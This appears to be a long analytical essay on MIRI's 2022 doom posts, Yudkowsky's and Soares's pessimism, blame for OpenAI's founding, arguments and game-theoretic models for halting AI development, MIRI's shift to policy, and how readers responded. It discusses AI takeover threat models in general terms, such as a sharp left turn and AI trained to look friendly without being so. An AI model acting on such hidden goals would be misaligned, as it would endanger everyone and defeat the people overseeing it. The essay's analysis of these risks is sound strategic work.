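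Soares thought alignment was an ordinary scientific problem that almost nobody was working on, so he predicted "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem too hard. Yudkowsky had written in point 38 that the lethal problems "are in fact out of reach". If Yudkowsky was right, researchers who worked on something easier did little to worsen humanity's chances, whereas if Soares was right, their choices were a main cause of the coming failure. Soares was much more polite than Yudkowsky, but his explanation puts more of the blame on the field.

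That responsibility also depends on whether the sharp left turn will happen. A researcher who doubts that it will is not neglecting the hard part by working on something else. Soares replied that denying a problem exists is different from solving it, which is true but does not show that the problem exists. In the comments, a defender of eliciting latent knowledge complained that Soares seemed to be saying only that the method might not work. The commenter found Soares's arguments about the difficulty of alignment too vague to engage with, but allowed that Soares might reasonably feel the same about the hopes behind the method.

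### What funders could not judge

In point 40, Yudkowsky warned that funders could not pay $5 million each to famous geniuses from other fields and expect great alignment research. Many of these people, he argued, had made their names in fields where results are quickly proved right or wrong, and might do much worse without that feedback. They had also chosen fields where others could see their brilliance, which were not necessarily the fields where humanity most needed it. They wouldn't know where the real difficulties lay. Funders couldn't tell good work from bad either, he wrote, "without me standing over their shoulders", and he no longer had the stamina for that.

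He conceded that very talented people had a better chance than a random person, especially if they were still in their twenties, were interested in the subject and had done the reading. He had slightly more hope for an arrangement in which funders credibly promised large rewards to anyone who had already produced good work, and separately paid advances to people who might produce some later.

Rewarding finished work has an advantage, since it is usually easier to judge a result than to predict one. But somebody still has to judge the work, and according to point 38 the field had no way to recognize progress. Unless Yudkowsky judged the entries himself, the prize could go to the same publishable work he was complaining about.

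Yudkowsky's criticism of funders is also awkward for MIRI, which had depended on some of them. If they could not tell good alignment research from bad, their grants to MIRI were no evidence that its research was good. From 2018 the institute kept most of its results internal, which gave outsiders even less evidence for judging its work. Yudkowsky did not accuse the funders of stinginess or bad faith. He had said in the September chat that more money would just produce more low-quality work, so on his account it is hard to say what they should have done differently, except follow his advice.

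### No plan, and little talk of one

Yudkowsky wrote in point 42 that "there's no plan". He thought any world that was going to survive would have had a written, public plan decades earlier, but he could see gaping holes in every candidate plan as soon as he looked at it. Most organizations lacked even a bad plan because, he wrote sarcastically, he hadn't taken the time to yell at each of them personally. He added that few even knew they ought to produce a *pretend* plan that would fool effective altruists too modest to trust their own judgment.

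In point 43 he described worlds that do better than ours, where leading people look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to others, and half of the people who would have gone into string theory work on alignment. When somebody there warns of a danger that could kill everyone, others respond with a solution or a reason not to worry. He complained that people in this world shrugged and asked how anyone could be sure. He also wrote that many of the better worlds would die anyway.

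MIRI does not do well by these standards. Its leaders gave up their main project at the end of 2020, and in 2021 Yudkowsky told his guests that he was not sure what to try himself. Outsiders had been able to inspect only part of the abandoned project.

Bensinger, commenting on "AGI Ruin", tried to explain why so few people had plans. He thought effective altruists and rationalists tended to approach AGI in one of two moods. Some treated it as a fun thought experiment, which let them think freely but gave them no reason to face practical obstacles. Others approached it as serious, respectable people would, and avoided anything that sounded strange. For years, both groups had "mostly managed to avert their gaze" from pivotal acts. He thought most of them would have agreed that if many groups deploy AGI, at least one will destroy the world, but they had not gone on to consider that one of the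 earliest groups must therefore find a fast way to stop the others. He recommended imagining oneself in charge of the first project to reach AGI, and listing what one would want to have prepared two or six years earlier.

A commenter offered the kinder explanation that many alignment researchers expected AI to improve gradually, with several groups close together and many smaller accidents along the way. In that case, nobody would have the chance to take one decisive action, and researchers would do better to improve their oversight of existing systems. The commenter still agreed that many people in technical research had never thought about how the whole effort was supposed to succeed.

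Another reader admitted deliberately avoiding the subject, reasoning that public discussion might give bad people ideas and presuming that people who were better at mathematics and philosophy were thinking about it in private. The reader now suspected that relying on them had been a "dereliction of duty". Bensinger answered that effective altruists' caution had "turned out to do more harm than good", and that they should very probably have acted differently from the start. He suggested that people first think privately, then talk with friends, and publish as the case for keeping quiet grew weaker.

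This comes closer to admitting harm than most of what MIRI's leaders wrote that year. Bensinger said "we" when describing the community's failure to take its thinking further. He did not single out MIRI, but it had been cautious in the same way. Even in "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky named a stand-in instead of the pivotal acts he knew of.

### The launch of OpenAI

The 2022 posts contain little about the companies' guilt. Yudkowsky wrote that the leaders of some big companies openly disdained all talk of AGI safety, and gave Facebook's AI laboratory as an example. Otherwise he mostly treated the companies as a hazard that would arrive at a certain time regardless of what anyone thought of it.

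In 2021 he had been much harsher. In a Twitter thread about the social status of billionaires, he wrote that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and destroyed an emerging spirit of cooperation in the field. He reckoned that nobody who took part in the launch had done anything else of comparable importance, so the value of their whole lives was their share of the damage "plus a rounding error". The billionaire in question was Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders.

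The September chat helps explain why OpenAI's founding ideal of openness alarmed Yudkowsky. He regarded the time left before AGI as a common resource, which researchers used up whenever they published. A result kept internal used up very little. Announcing it used more, and releasing the paper, the code and then the trained model used progressively more. Each step also brought the researchers more prestige. Yudkowsky did not expect people to give up salaries and promotions for the common good, so he wanted companies, DeepMind above all, to reward researchers who kept their discoveries quiet.

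One LessWrong reader described three ways OpenAI might have done harm. It had encouraged the view that researchers should share their work with everyone, which would put pressure on any lab that later wanted to be careful. It had created a second leading AGI lab, and two are harder to coordinate than one. It had also made public how reliably language models improve as they grow, which attracted competitors and investment. The reader thought most of this would have happened eventually, and that OpenAI had brought it forward.

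Others doubted that there had been much cooperation to destroy. One believed the race was already out of control, with competitors nobody could name. Another pointed out that DeepMind had much more money than OpenAI, so if larger language models lead to AGI and DeepMind had been the first to show it, there might have been *less* time between that discovery and AGI.

Commenters also disagreed about whether OpenAI's founders had consulted anyone first. One LessWrong commenter used OpenAI as a cautionary tale, claiming that Musk had been determined to act before talking to anybody. A second commenter called this misleading, because months before the launch Sam Altman had given a dinner in Menlo Park to discuss starting an AI research organization. The guests included Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei, Olah and Christiano. The first commenter thanked the second for the information,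 and was sad that nobody from MIRI or with a similar outlook was on the list.

The guest list makes it harder to blame OpenAI on people outside the safety community. Christiano later worked on alignment there for years, and Amodei and Olah worked there before they helped found Anthropic. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. In 2021 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum brought up the grant and the movement's habit of advertising non-safety jobs at OpenAI. If Yudkowsky was right about the launch, that grant was a much more serious mistake than paying for forgettable papers, but he did not mention it in either of the main 2022 posts. A researcher who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019 wrote that people with inside experience of OpenAI and a bad impression of it felt unable to speak freely.

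### Was the problem technical or social?

About a month before this outburst, Yudkowsky had given an answer that seems to excuse almost everyone. A guest in the September chat asked whether the outlook was grim mainly because of technical or social difficulties, and he replied, "Technical difficulties". He said everybody would still die in a much better social situation, because a handful of cooperating projects or major governments could not prevent somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later, unless the governments were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

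The guest said this sounded like a very large coordination problem. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't been considering a humanity with a "collective telepathic hivemind". He had once written fiction about a world that stopped all progress in computing and built powerful machines only at a single hidden base, but he said Earth was never going to do that. At any remotely plausible level of cooperation, he said, "we have a technical problem". He called the problem technical because he had already ruled out a social solution.

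When MIRI published the transcript, Yudkowsky added a preface to soften it. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had reminded him that people who think cooperation is impossible will not attempt it. Yudkowsky agreed and wrote that it was better for the world to end a year later than immediately.

Soares was no more hopeful about the companies. He wrote that the chance to get them to cooperate had passed "in, like, late 2015". He named no company, but OpenAI's founders announced it that December. He still supported attempts to form an alliance, because an alliance would relieve some of the time pressure. He wrote that good enough global coordination would even be a way to win, though the world was nowhere near it.

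The launch of one company could have "trashed" humanity's chances even if cooperation could only have bought time, provided those chances were already tiny. Suppose people survive only if they find a technical solution and cooperate well enough to use it. With a 1 percent chance of a solution and a 50 percent chance of cooperation, they have a 0.5 percent chance of survival. An event that cuts the chance of cooperation to 5 percent reduces their chance of survival to 0.05 percent. They lose nine tenths of their chance, or about 3.3 bits of dignity, but they would almost certainly have died without the event.

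The blame therefore amounts to much less than its wording suggests. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading group became able to destroy the world, five other groups would be able to as well. Removing one company might delay disaster by a year or two. If the right kind of research needed a century at its current pace, as Soares guessed, two extra years would supply about 2 percent of it. The delay would help far more if many more people used it to work on the central problem. But Soares had already complained that too few people did, and MIRI was partly responsible for that neglect, since it had been recruiting people to the subject for longer than almost anyone.

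### The part the posts leave out

Yudkowsky did not mention in either of the main 2022 posts that his own talks and introductions may have helped to create DeepMind. The evidence that they did is secondhand, from a later debate on LessWrong.

The evidence on OpenAI is of mixed quality. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), an anonymous blog post, credits Yudkowsky with helping to convince Musk that the risk was serious. Altman went further, writing on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling a critic and may have exaggerated, but he was in a position to know.

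In 2021 Alexander Berger, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders, had raised the same question about Yudkowsky's wider circle. He described the writer Michael Nielsen's view that effective altruists' worries about AI had helped to cause the creation of both DeepMind and OpenAI, and had sped up AI in general. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right, or that the effect was clearly bad. But he thought that well-meant warnings could have done harm in this way, and he had not seen the community grapple with that possibility much. According to the introduction to Ezra Klein's 2025 interview with Yudkowsky, many of the people Yudkowsky had influenced had gone to work for AI companies.

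Some readers believe Yudkowsky has admitted all this. One LessWrong commenter claimed he had admitted that his efforts mainly got a great many people interested in AI, helped both companies come into existence and made the situation dramatically worse. Another reader vaguely remembered similar remarks, but recalled a tweet in which he blamed Musk. If Yudkowsky did say this, he conceded that MIRI did harm, which he does not do in either of the main 2022 posts.

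There is a good case that somebody would have built such companies anyway. In 2013 Google bought a neural network company that Geoffrey Hinton had started with two students, and Facebook opened its AI laboratory under Yann LeCun. Both were interested because neural networks had just become much better at recognizing images, and neither needed a warning about superintelligence. Yudkowsky made the same point in his own list, where he wrote that GPUs were everywhere and that people constantly published better algorithms. This is stronger evidence that powerful AI would have come anyway than that it would have come as soon. In 2013, AGI was still an eccentric goal, and DeepMind's founders needed investors who took it seriously.

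The reader who doubted the confession also thought OpenAI and DeepMind were better than the likely alternatives. Ten years earlier, this reader had expected AGI to come from a financial firm or from Google, Microsoft or Facebook, and now considered it a clear win that these two were leading instead. The leaders of both had at least heard the arguments about extinction. So Yudkowsky's talks and introductions may have sped up AI, but may also have put somewhat more careful people in the lead. Nobody can say with confidence which effect was larger.

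Yudkowsky had not allowed for such uncertainty when he judged OpenAI's founders. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum extended his standard to the people who popularized AI safety, and argued that if the launch was as bad as Yudkowsky said, even a small contribution to it by them would outweigh all the good the movement had done. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to popularize AI safety. By that standard he too did almost nothing but harm, so the standard is probably too severe, both for him and for the founders. But his 2022 account of who had failed would have been fairer if he had asked whether his own popularizing contributed to the launch.

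### From accommodation to open criticism

Before 2022, MIRI generally tried to get along with the AI companies and with effective altruists. Later it attacked them openly. Benjamin Hoffman, a longtime member and critic of the rationalist community who writes as Benquo, objected in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* (Benquo, 2025) that MIRI had changed its behavior without explaining why the earlier approach had seemed wise. He agreed with the basic picture in "Death with Dignity" and thought that the post, together with what had happened at OpenAI, showed that the political strategy behind AI safety had failed. He thought the post should have been a moment to "halt, melt, catch fire", LessWrong slang for stopping everything and re-examining one's assumptions. He had expected a lot of open-minded discussion of what went wrong, "not just a pivot".

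One commenter accepted that MIRI had become much more willing to criticize companies and effective altruists in public, and asked Benquo what other new thinking he wanted. Benquo replied that without an investigation of why being agreeable had once looked like a plausible strategy, MIRI's leaders would keep treating an adversary as part of the environment. His point was that a company, unlike the weather, can negotiate with its critics, deceive them, and encourage them to cooperate because their cooperation is useful to it.

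The commenter agreed in principle but assumed that MIRI had carried out such an investigation privately. In the commenter's view, the important thing was whether MIRI now opposed its adversaries effectively, and it did not owe the public an account of its reasoning. This is a reasonable defense of MIRI's present policy, but it offers little to people who had followed the old policy on MIRI's advice, or to outsiders who want to know whether the new one rests on better judgment. In April 2022, Yudkowsky had reported only that his years of trying not to alarm people had not worked.

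One commenter could not tell which failures Benquo wanted MIRI to discuss, apart from the existence of OpenAI. Another thought that any group that misses its goal after ten years ought to ask why, and that expecting such a review would make people choose more carefully. But this commenter thought a review would suit the Center for Applied Rationality, a sister organization that taught reasoning skills, better than MIRI, because MIRI had taken on a great scientific challenge with a deadline that others controlled, so its failure was weaker evidence about its own decisions. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had spent many hundreds of hours on something like a postmortem of the whole movement and was annoyed by the claim that nobody had tried. Benquo answered that Habryka had complained about the problems without developing a theory to explain them.

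One commenter suggested that Yudkowsky had written "Death with Dignity" to provoke the reckoning that Benquo wanted. Another found this implausible, since Yudkowsky had founded MIRI, made its key decisions and long defended its secrecy, and would hardly have invited readers to work out what was wrong with them. But the post did have that effect on at least one reader, who had stopped believing that MIRI was working on a plan to solve the problem and concluded that he would have to take responsibility for it himself.

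## Was it a mistake to assume that AI development could not be stopped?

When Yudkowsky called the problem technical, he was assuming that people would keep building more powerful AI until somebody built a lethal one. Much of the pessimism in the 2022 posts depends on this assumption. If people could stop, nobody would have to align a superintelligence on the first try before a rival built one. Within a year of "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky was publicly asking governments to stop AI development, and by 2024 MIRI had made stopping it its main goal.

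### What the posts took for granted

In point 4 of MIRI's "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky wrote that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because better chips and algorithms let ever weaker groups build it. Even if every powerful group held back together, he wrote, they would only postpone the deadline. The one exception he allowed was bringing progress in both hardware and software to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth". He didn't argue that this was impossible, but went on to explain why building only weak AI would not help.

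In the April post, Yudkowsky is pessimistic about people rather than chips. He wrote that, thanks to MIRI, at least some people knew why training an AI to look friendly does not make it friendly. But he predicted that "nobody's going to listen to those people, in the end", because others would say more comforting things that suited the politics of the moment. He thought that even if people did listen, it would not help much, since if DeepMind and Anthropic were cautious, Facebook would build the dangerous AI anyway.

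Yudkowsky could be wrong about whether people would listen and still be right that persuading them would not help. Anyone can test whether people listen by explaining the danger to them. Whether persuasion helps depends on who is persuaded. If one company stops, its rivals can continue, but a government can stop every company in its territory, and a few governments acting together could keep most advanced chips away from everyone else. Yudkowsky's example involved companies changing their minds one at a time, so it provides little evidence about what governments could do.

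In a passage that a commenter quoted in the autumn of 2022, Yudkowsky accepted that controlling chips might be possible if only a few suppliers could make the processors. He compared this to nuclear weapons, which spread slowly partly because not every country can mine uranium and the great powers did not want others to have the bomb. But bombs did not "produce streams of gold" and then ignite the atmosphere if somebody turned the stream up too high. Countries lose little income by doing without nuclear weapons, whereas each step toward AGI might make somebody richer until the last one killed everyone. Nobody would know in advance which step would be the last.

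### Would a smaller disaster have helped?

Some people hoped that governments would act after a *warning shot*, an alarming AI failure that people survive. Soares disagreed in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), basing his argument on the response to COVID. In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, as practice for AI. His test was whether they could get a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study them.

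He thought this should be far easier than restraining AI. A pandemic had just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, while the research had hardly any economic interests behind it, only "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". Huge economic interests favored rushing ahead with AI, and the argument that it would be catastrophic was more abstract. By October 2022 he judged that the effort on biological risks had achieved "approximately nothing".

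Soares had some sympathy for the reply that effective altruists were still too young and unknown for governments to take their advice, and that they would be more senior if another pandemic came in twenty years. But he asked why anyone should expect the voices of reason to be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

Several readers thought he was giving up on governments after very little evidence. One asked who had made the "valiant effort" he described, since nobody had named a campaign or a policy paper. A reader in Britain had found it easy to influence policy during the pandemic and was disappointed that more people weren't trying. The US Congress had dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a large spending bill, and a reader who knew something of the negotiations thought too little had been done to build public support for the money. Another listed cases in which governments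 had acted strongly or sensibly, including the Y2K computer bug and the tracking of asteroids, which they dealt with without waiting for a disaster, and the American program to secure Soviet nuclear weapons.

A reader with experience of such work said activists normally expect to spend six to ten years on a major reform and to fail several times. The reader cited a campaign that cost $100 million over eight years and helped win Medicare the right to negotiate drug prices. Soares's test had lasted less than two years, so by this standard it proved little. The reader was too hopeful about some things, though, and counted Sam Bankman-Fried's arrival as a political donor as a sign of progress. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November.

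A defender of Soares replied that Soares had never assumed governments always fail, but thought AGI was harder than anything they had managed before, so their success with Y2K did not show they could handle it. The defender said Soares had more hope for companies, because the best companies seemed closer to being able to handle the problem than the best governments did. This is a reasonable argument if governments have to do something delicate, such as judging whether a new AI is safe. But banning large training runs takes much less judgment, and governments have a lot of experience with bans.

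Others worried that a warning shot would backfire by convincing people that AI was powerful and worth much more investment. ChatGPT, though not a disaster, soon made people both more worried about AI and more eager to pay for it.

### The case for slowing down

Within about a week of "Death with Dignity", the LessWrong user lc asked why people who thought alignment was hopeless weren't trying to delay AGI. The post, "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like", compared AGI to an Iranian nuclear bomb. Israel builds missile defenses, but it also delays the bomb through sanctions, sabotage and efforts to persuade Iranian scientists to defect. Iran may still get the bomb eventually, but Israelis are safer each year that it doesn't have one.

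For AI, lc suggested only peaceful persuasion, by an organization that would talk to researchers at DeepMind and similar companies. The post described one attempt to persuade EleutherAI, a group that released large language models for anyone to use. Many of its members already agreed that AGI was dangerous. After about an hour of polite argument in the group's chat, some of them admitted that one of their publications had been a bad idea, or that they might have an unhealthy interest in publishing cool things. lc thought the conversation had helped but wasn't sure.

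lc was surprised that the subject was close to taboo among people who had devoted their lives to preventing an AI catastrophe. Commenters suggested several reasons. Researchers who feel accused might stop listening to anyone who worries about AI, and the first to quit might be those who cared most about safety. One commenter had avoided calling for bans because the only recognized experts on AGI worked in the industry, and it had seemed wiser to win them over first. The commenter compared this to petroleum engineers being the only experts on climate change, but had since changed their mind about bans, partly because AGI now seemed likely around 2030 rather than 2040.

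The post was popular, with 675 points on LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI* topic page. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, another post from that spring, criticized MIRI's message more directly. It argued that even if MIRI was best suited to alignment research, MIRI could have said that alignment did not seem to be working and that everyone else should try something different.

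The most thorough case for trying to slow AI development came from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) appeared on 22 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. It imagines very clever people who try to save the world by building a godlike, perfectly good AI, and who give up after fifteen years. When somebody suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI instead, they reply that this would mean coordinating many people and that they aren't delusional.

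Grace was not certain that slowing AI was a good idea, but she thought it deserved a "probably" until someone had examined it. She objected that people responded to enormous difficulties in alignment with enormous efforts, but treated the difficulties of slowing AI as a reason not to try. She also suspected that they treated any limited effect as no effect, and so dismissed any delay that would not last forever. Point 4 is open to this criticism because it treats delay as hardly worth considering, although Yudkowsky had already accepted that the world ending later was better than it ending immediately.

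She gave examples of valuable technologies that people had held back. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who tried to modify babies' genes. These examples show that an economic advantage is not always enough to make people build something, but AI may be harder to hold back because it promises more immediate profit than most of these technologies.

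### When it makes sense to race

The most common objection was that if careful people stopped, reckless ones would win the race. Grace examined this with a simple two-player game in which each player can build a powerful technology or hold back. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and one who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. In this ordinary arms race, each player does better by building, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither built.

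She then added a chance that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10 units. If that chance is 50 percent, one player's average results are as follows.

| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This player builds | −6 | −1 |
| This player holds back | −10 | 0 |

Now each player's best choice is to do whatever the other does. If both are holding back, neither has a reason to start, so they need to trust each other but don't need anyone to force them.

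In the same game, the best choice depends on p, the chance of destruction. Building alone yields 9 − 20p on average, which is better than holding back only when p is below 45 percent. If the other player builds, joining in yields −1 − 10p instead of −10, which is better only when p is below 90 percent. So a player should always build if the risk is below 45 percent, copy the other player if it is between 45 and 90 percent, and never build if it is above 90 percent. Grace made up the payoffs and wouldn't have wanted anyone to rely on the exact percentages, but people who are as sure of disaster as Yudkowsky have no reason to race in this game, even against a rival who does.

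Most people building AI in 2022 were much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. Grace cited a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of destroying humanity. In her game, players who accept that estimate will race, while players who share Yudkowsky's will stop. Changing what people believe could therefore change what they do, so whether it was a mistake to assume that AI development could not be stopped depends largely on whether Yudkowsky was right that nobody would listen.

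Grace thought it would be fairly easy to convince people. Before the pandemic she had often talked about AI risk with Uber drivers, and she could not remember having trouble discussing it with strangers, some of whom were already worried. A reader replied that their own friends and family always thought such talk was crazy. Neither had a representative sample, but Grace had at least talked to people outside the field.

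Grace also quoted Steven Byrnes, who expected that an attempt to slow AI through regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought it would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Grace replied that many of those researchers were worried themselves, and that none of them had a right to endanger the world. She added that if the AI safety community really couldn't risk offending them, somebody outside it could make the case for slowing AI.

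### MIRI changes its mind

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky answered in TIME that six months was nowhere near enough, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his plan, governments would shut down the large computer clusters, track every GPU sold, and limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, other countries should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

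This turned the exception in point 4 into a policy. Yudkowsky wanted governments to keep lowering the limit on computing power because better algorithms allow people to do more with the same chips. If the computing power needed to build a lethal AI halved every year, a fixed limit at a thousandth of today's requirement would protect people for only about ten years, but a limit that also halved every year could keep protecting them. Yudkowsky had become slightly more hopeful about politics, though he had not changed his mind about the technology.

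He said friends had told him that when people outside the AI industry first heard about the danger, they said maybe nobody should build AGI. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. The day after the article appeared, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had thought governments were very unlikely to adopt such a ban. "I assumed that this concept had no popular support," he said. "Maybe I assumed incorrectly." Although he still expected everyone to die, it now seemed foolish and undignified to him not even to say what ought to happen.

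MIRI made the change official in its January 2024 strategy update, in which Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, put policy first, public communication second and research third. Until recently, MIRI had placed much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, because reaching and enforcing one was so obviously difficult. But its leaders had since become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had found the public and policymakers "more receptive" to arguments about extinction than they had expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week.

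ChatGPT and GPT-4 contributed to both changes by getting more people talking about AI and by making some people at MIRI think that developers might need few or no further discoveries to build an AI able to destroy the world. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

Bourgon described policy work as very unlikely to save humanity but more promising than any other plan MIRI knew of. If governments would not agree to a halt, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, disagreed in a footnote with putting research last. She argued that MIRI's real advantage was technical, and that evidence for regulators and laboratory leaders would do more good than philosophical arguments for the public. She doubted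 that regulation would achieve much within three years.

MIRI soon made its goal more definite. Its communications strategy that year was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere, and it maintained that nothing less would be enough. That April it also revived its newsletter after almost two years (MIRI, 2024). When Roko, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked what the institute was doing, a staff member described a new technical AI governance team, a communications team, some work in Washington, and much less alignment research than before.

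In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that presents the danger of AI and calls for an international halt. It let MIRI reach people who would never read a list of 43 points on LessWrong. Donors learned in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that the institute's next projects would be unlike anything it had tried, so its past was little help in judging them. The book was the best available evidence that MIRI could do well at something outside its usual work.

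The practical objections remain. In an online debate in 2025, one skeptic predicted that the United States and China would both sign a treaty on large data centers and then secretly build their own. Another participant answered that it would be hard to hide them from foreign intelligence services. But that year's improvements in AI reasoning came mostly from relatively cheap further training of existing models, and companies keep some of their best methods secret. Software is still the harder of the two things that Yudkowsky thought people would have to stop, because inspectors can look for a warehouse full of chips much more easily than for a new method.

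### Did the world change, or had MIRI misjudged it?

MIRI's leaders had a good reason to say that the world had changed, since a campaign that might have seemed ridiculous in 2021 could get a hearing two years later. In November 2021, a Pew Research Center survey found that 37 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 38 percent in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and 52 percent by August 2023. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, also began to warn the public about extinction.

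But Yudkowsky had assumed that there was *no* popular support for stopping, which was wrong even before ChatGPT. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans about developing AGI, meaning machines that could do almost all economically important work better than a typical person. Of those surveyed, 31 percent supported it and 27 percent opposed it, while 82 percent thought robots and AI needed careful management. At the time, MIRI was putting most of its effort into research and aiming most of its outreach at technical audiences.

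The people who encouraged Yudkowsky in 2023 were reacting to an argument they had just heard. ChatGPT probably made it easier to believe, but MIRI could have tried the argument on ordinary people at any time. A poll would have cost a small part of the institute's yearly budget. Its leaders had spent so long trying to persuade AI researchers that they seem to have assumed everyone else would respond the same way. But the researchers had careers and reputations at stake, and may well have been among the hardest people to convince.

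None of this shows that MIRI could have won a halt if it had started sooner. Answering a poll takes little effort, and few voters choose a candidate because of a danger they rarely think about. In 2021 a campaigner could have shown politicians GPT-3, but it impressed mainly people who already followed AI. Soares was also right that the pandemic had not produced the bans he wanted. No government stopped AI development because of ChatGPT, either.

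MIRI lost time to prepare. It gave up its main research project at the end of 2020 and first called publicly for a worldwide halt 27 months later. In between, its staff looked for better plans, continued some research on a smaller scale, debated other researchers and wrote up their views. According to Roko, MIRI had 11 people on the payroll and about $20 million in assets at the end of 2022, so it could have afforded to hire a few people to learn how governments work. But it only began building up its outreach in 2023. The staff member who answered Roko's question explained that 2024 had looked quiet partly because the institute was still making the change. The book appeared almost three years after ChatGPT.

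*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* explains why preparation mattered. ChatGPT worked immediately as a warning shot for the writer, but only because the writer had spent years thinking about what such a machine would mean and what regulation would require. The paper compares this to setting up a row of dominoes for ChatGPT to knock over. Others who saw the same program had not prepared in this way. If MIRI had spent 2021 and 2022 drafting treaty terms and getting to know officials, it would have had something to offer when politicians began asking about extinction.

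Yudkowsky had practically recommended this in April, when he told readers to prepare for a miracle. The next pleasant surprise was political, and MIRI had prepared mainly for technical ones. It was reasonable to think a halt was unlikely, and it still is. His mistake was to treat an unlikely halt as not worth preparing for, even though he was asking other people to work on alignment at odds he rounded to zero.

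Soares's argument has held up better, at least as a warning against relying on a disaster to persuade people. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that many early writers on AI safety expected no meaningful warning before a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe without warning now looks less likely. But it also says that almost nobody is planning how to respond to one. Without a plan, governments could take strong action that doesn't address the danger, or spend the first few months arguing over what happened.

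### A halt in 2026

No government has adopted the ban that Yudkowsky described in TIME. Even the companies' own calls for restraint in 2026 were about controlling the pace of AI. They included a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and a September essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to do the first without waiting for anyone else. These proposals fall far short of what MIRI wants, but in 2022 Yudkowsky did not expect the leading companies to ask for even this much.

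Governments have begun to talk about the danger without giving themselves the power to stop it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". Four days later, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump had said that weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

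## Did the posts inform readers honestly or demoralize them?

"Death with Dignity" appeared long before governments began to listen to warnings about AI. Most of its first readers already feared AI, and some had built their careers around preventing a catastrophe. The post drew 546 comments. Some readers thanked Yudkowsky for saying what he believed, and others complained that he had made it harder to keep working. Both groups could be right, because an honest forecast can discourage people.

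### Relief at dropping the pretense

One reader did not know whether Yudkowsky was right about the odds, but thought it sane and healthy to stop having to believe, or pretend, that some plan was going to work. The reader compared this to "falling out of an illusion and noticing your feet on the ground", and found it easier to be creative in that state. Another agreed that facing the facts gave access to a fuller range of emotions, but did not find it more joyful.

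A LessWrong user called P. decided to work on alignment because of the post. P. had also read a report by Christiano's research center, thought its strategy unworkable, and concluded that nobody knew what to do and that the experts could not be relied on to save the world. P. planned to spend four free days later that month finding out whether progress seemed possible, but lived in Europe, knew of no suitable organizations there, and expected alignment to be a hobby. A second reader reported the same experience and said their life had changed "somewhat radically". A third, Aditya, had also decided not to leave the problem to experts, and said the post was not demotivating, since Yudkowsky "is not a god".

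Others asked how they could help without doing alignment research. One commenter asked a volunteer, who could program but had little experience with AI, to name five or six ways a conference on AI safety could do more harm than good. The volunteer's answers included a speaker who brings up eugenics in front of reporters and a bus crash that kills several important researchers. The commenter thought the answers were a good sign and suggested helping to build the movement. So the post led at least a few people to offer their time, though comments from that week can't show how many were still working on AI safety a year later.

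The best argument for telling people bad news came from the LessWrong user Vaniver, who compared the field to an air force that keeps sending bombers far behind enemy defenses and wonders why they never hit anything. People who learn where the front line is may be less eager to fight, but they can choose targets within reach. Vaniver thought lying to maintain morale made no sense in an intellectual war. Telling people alignment is easy may attract some researchers, but it also reassures AI developers that they can go ahead because somebody else is handling safety.

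Vaniver also imagined someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be so valuable. The project looks less and less likely to work, but this person refuses to give up because too much is at stake. Someone who could admit the project was hopeless might build a flying car instead.

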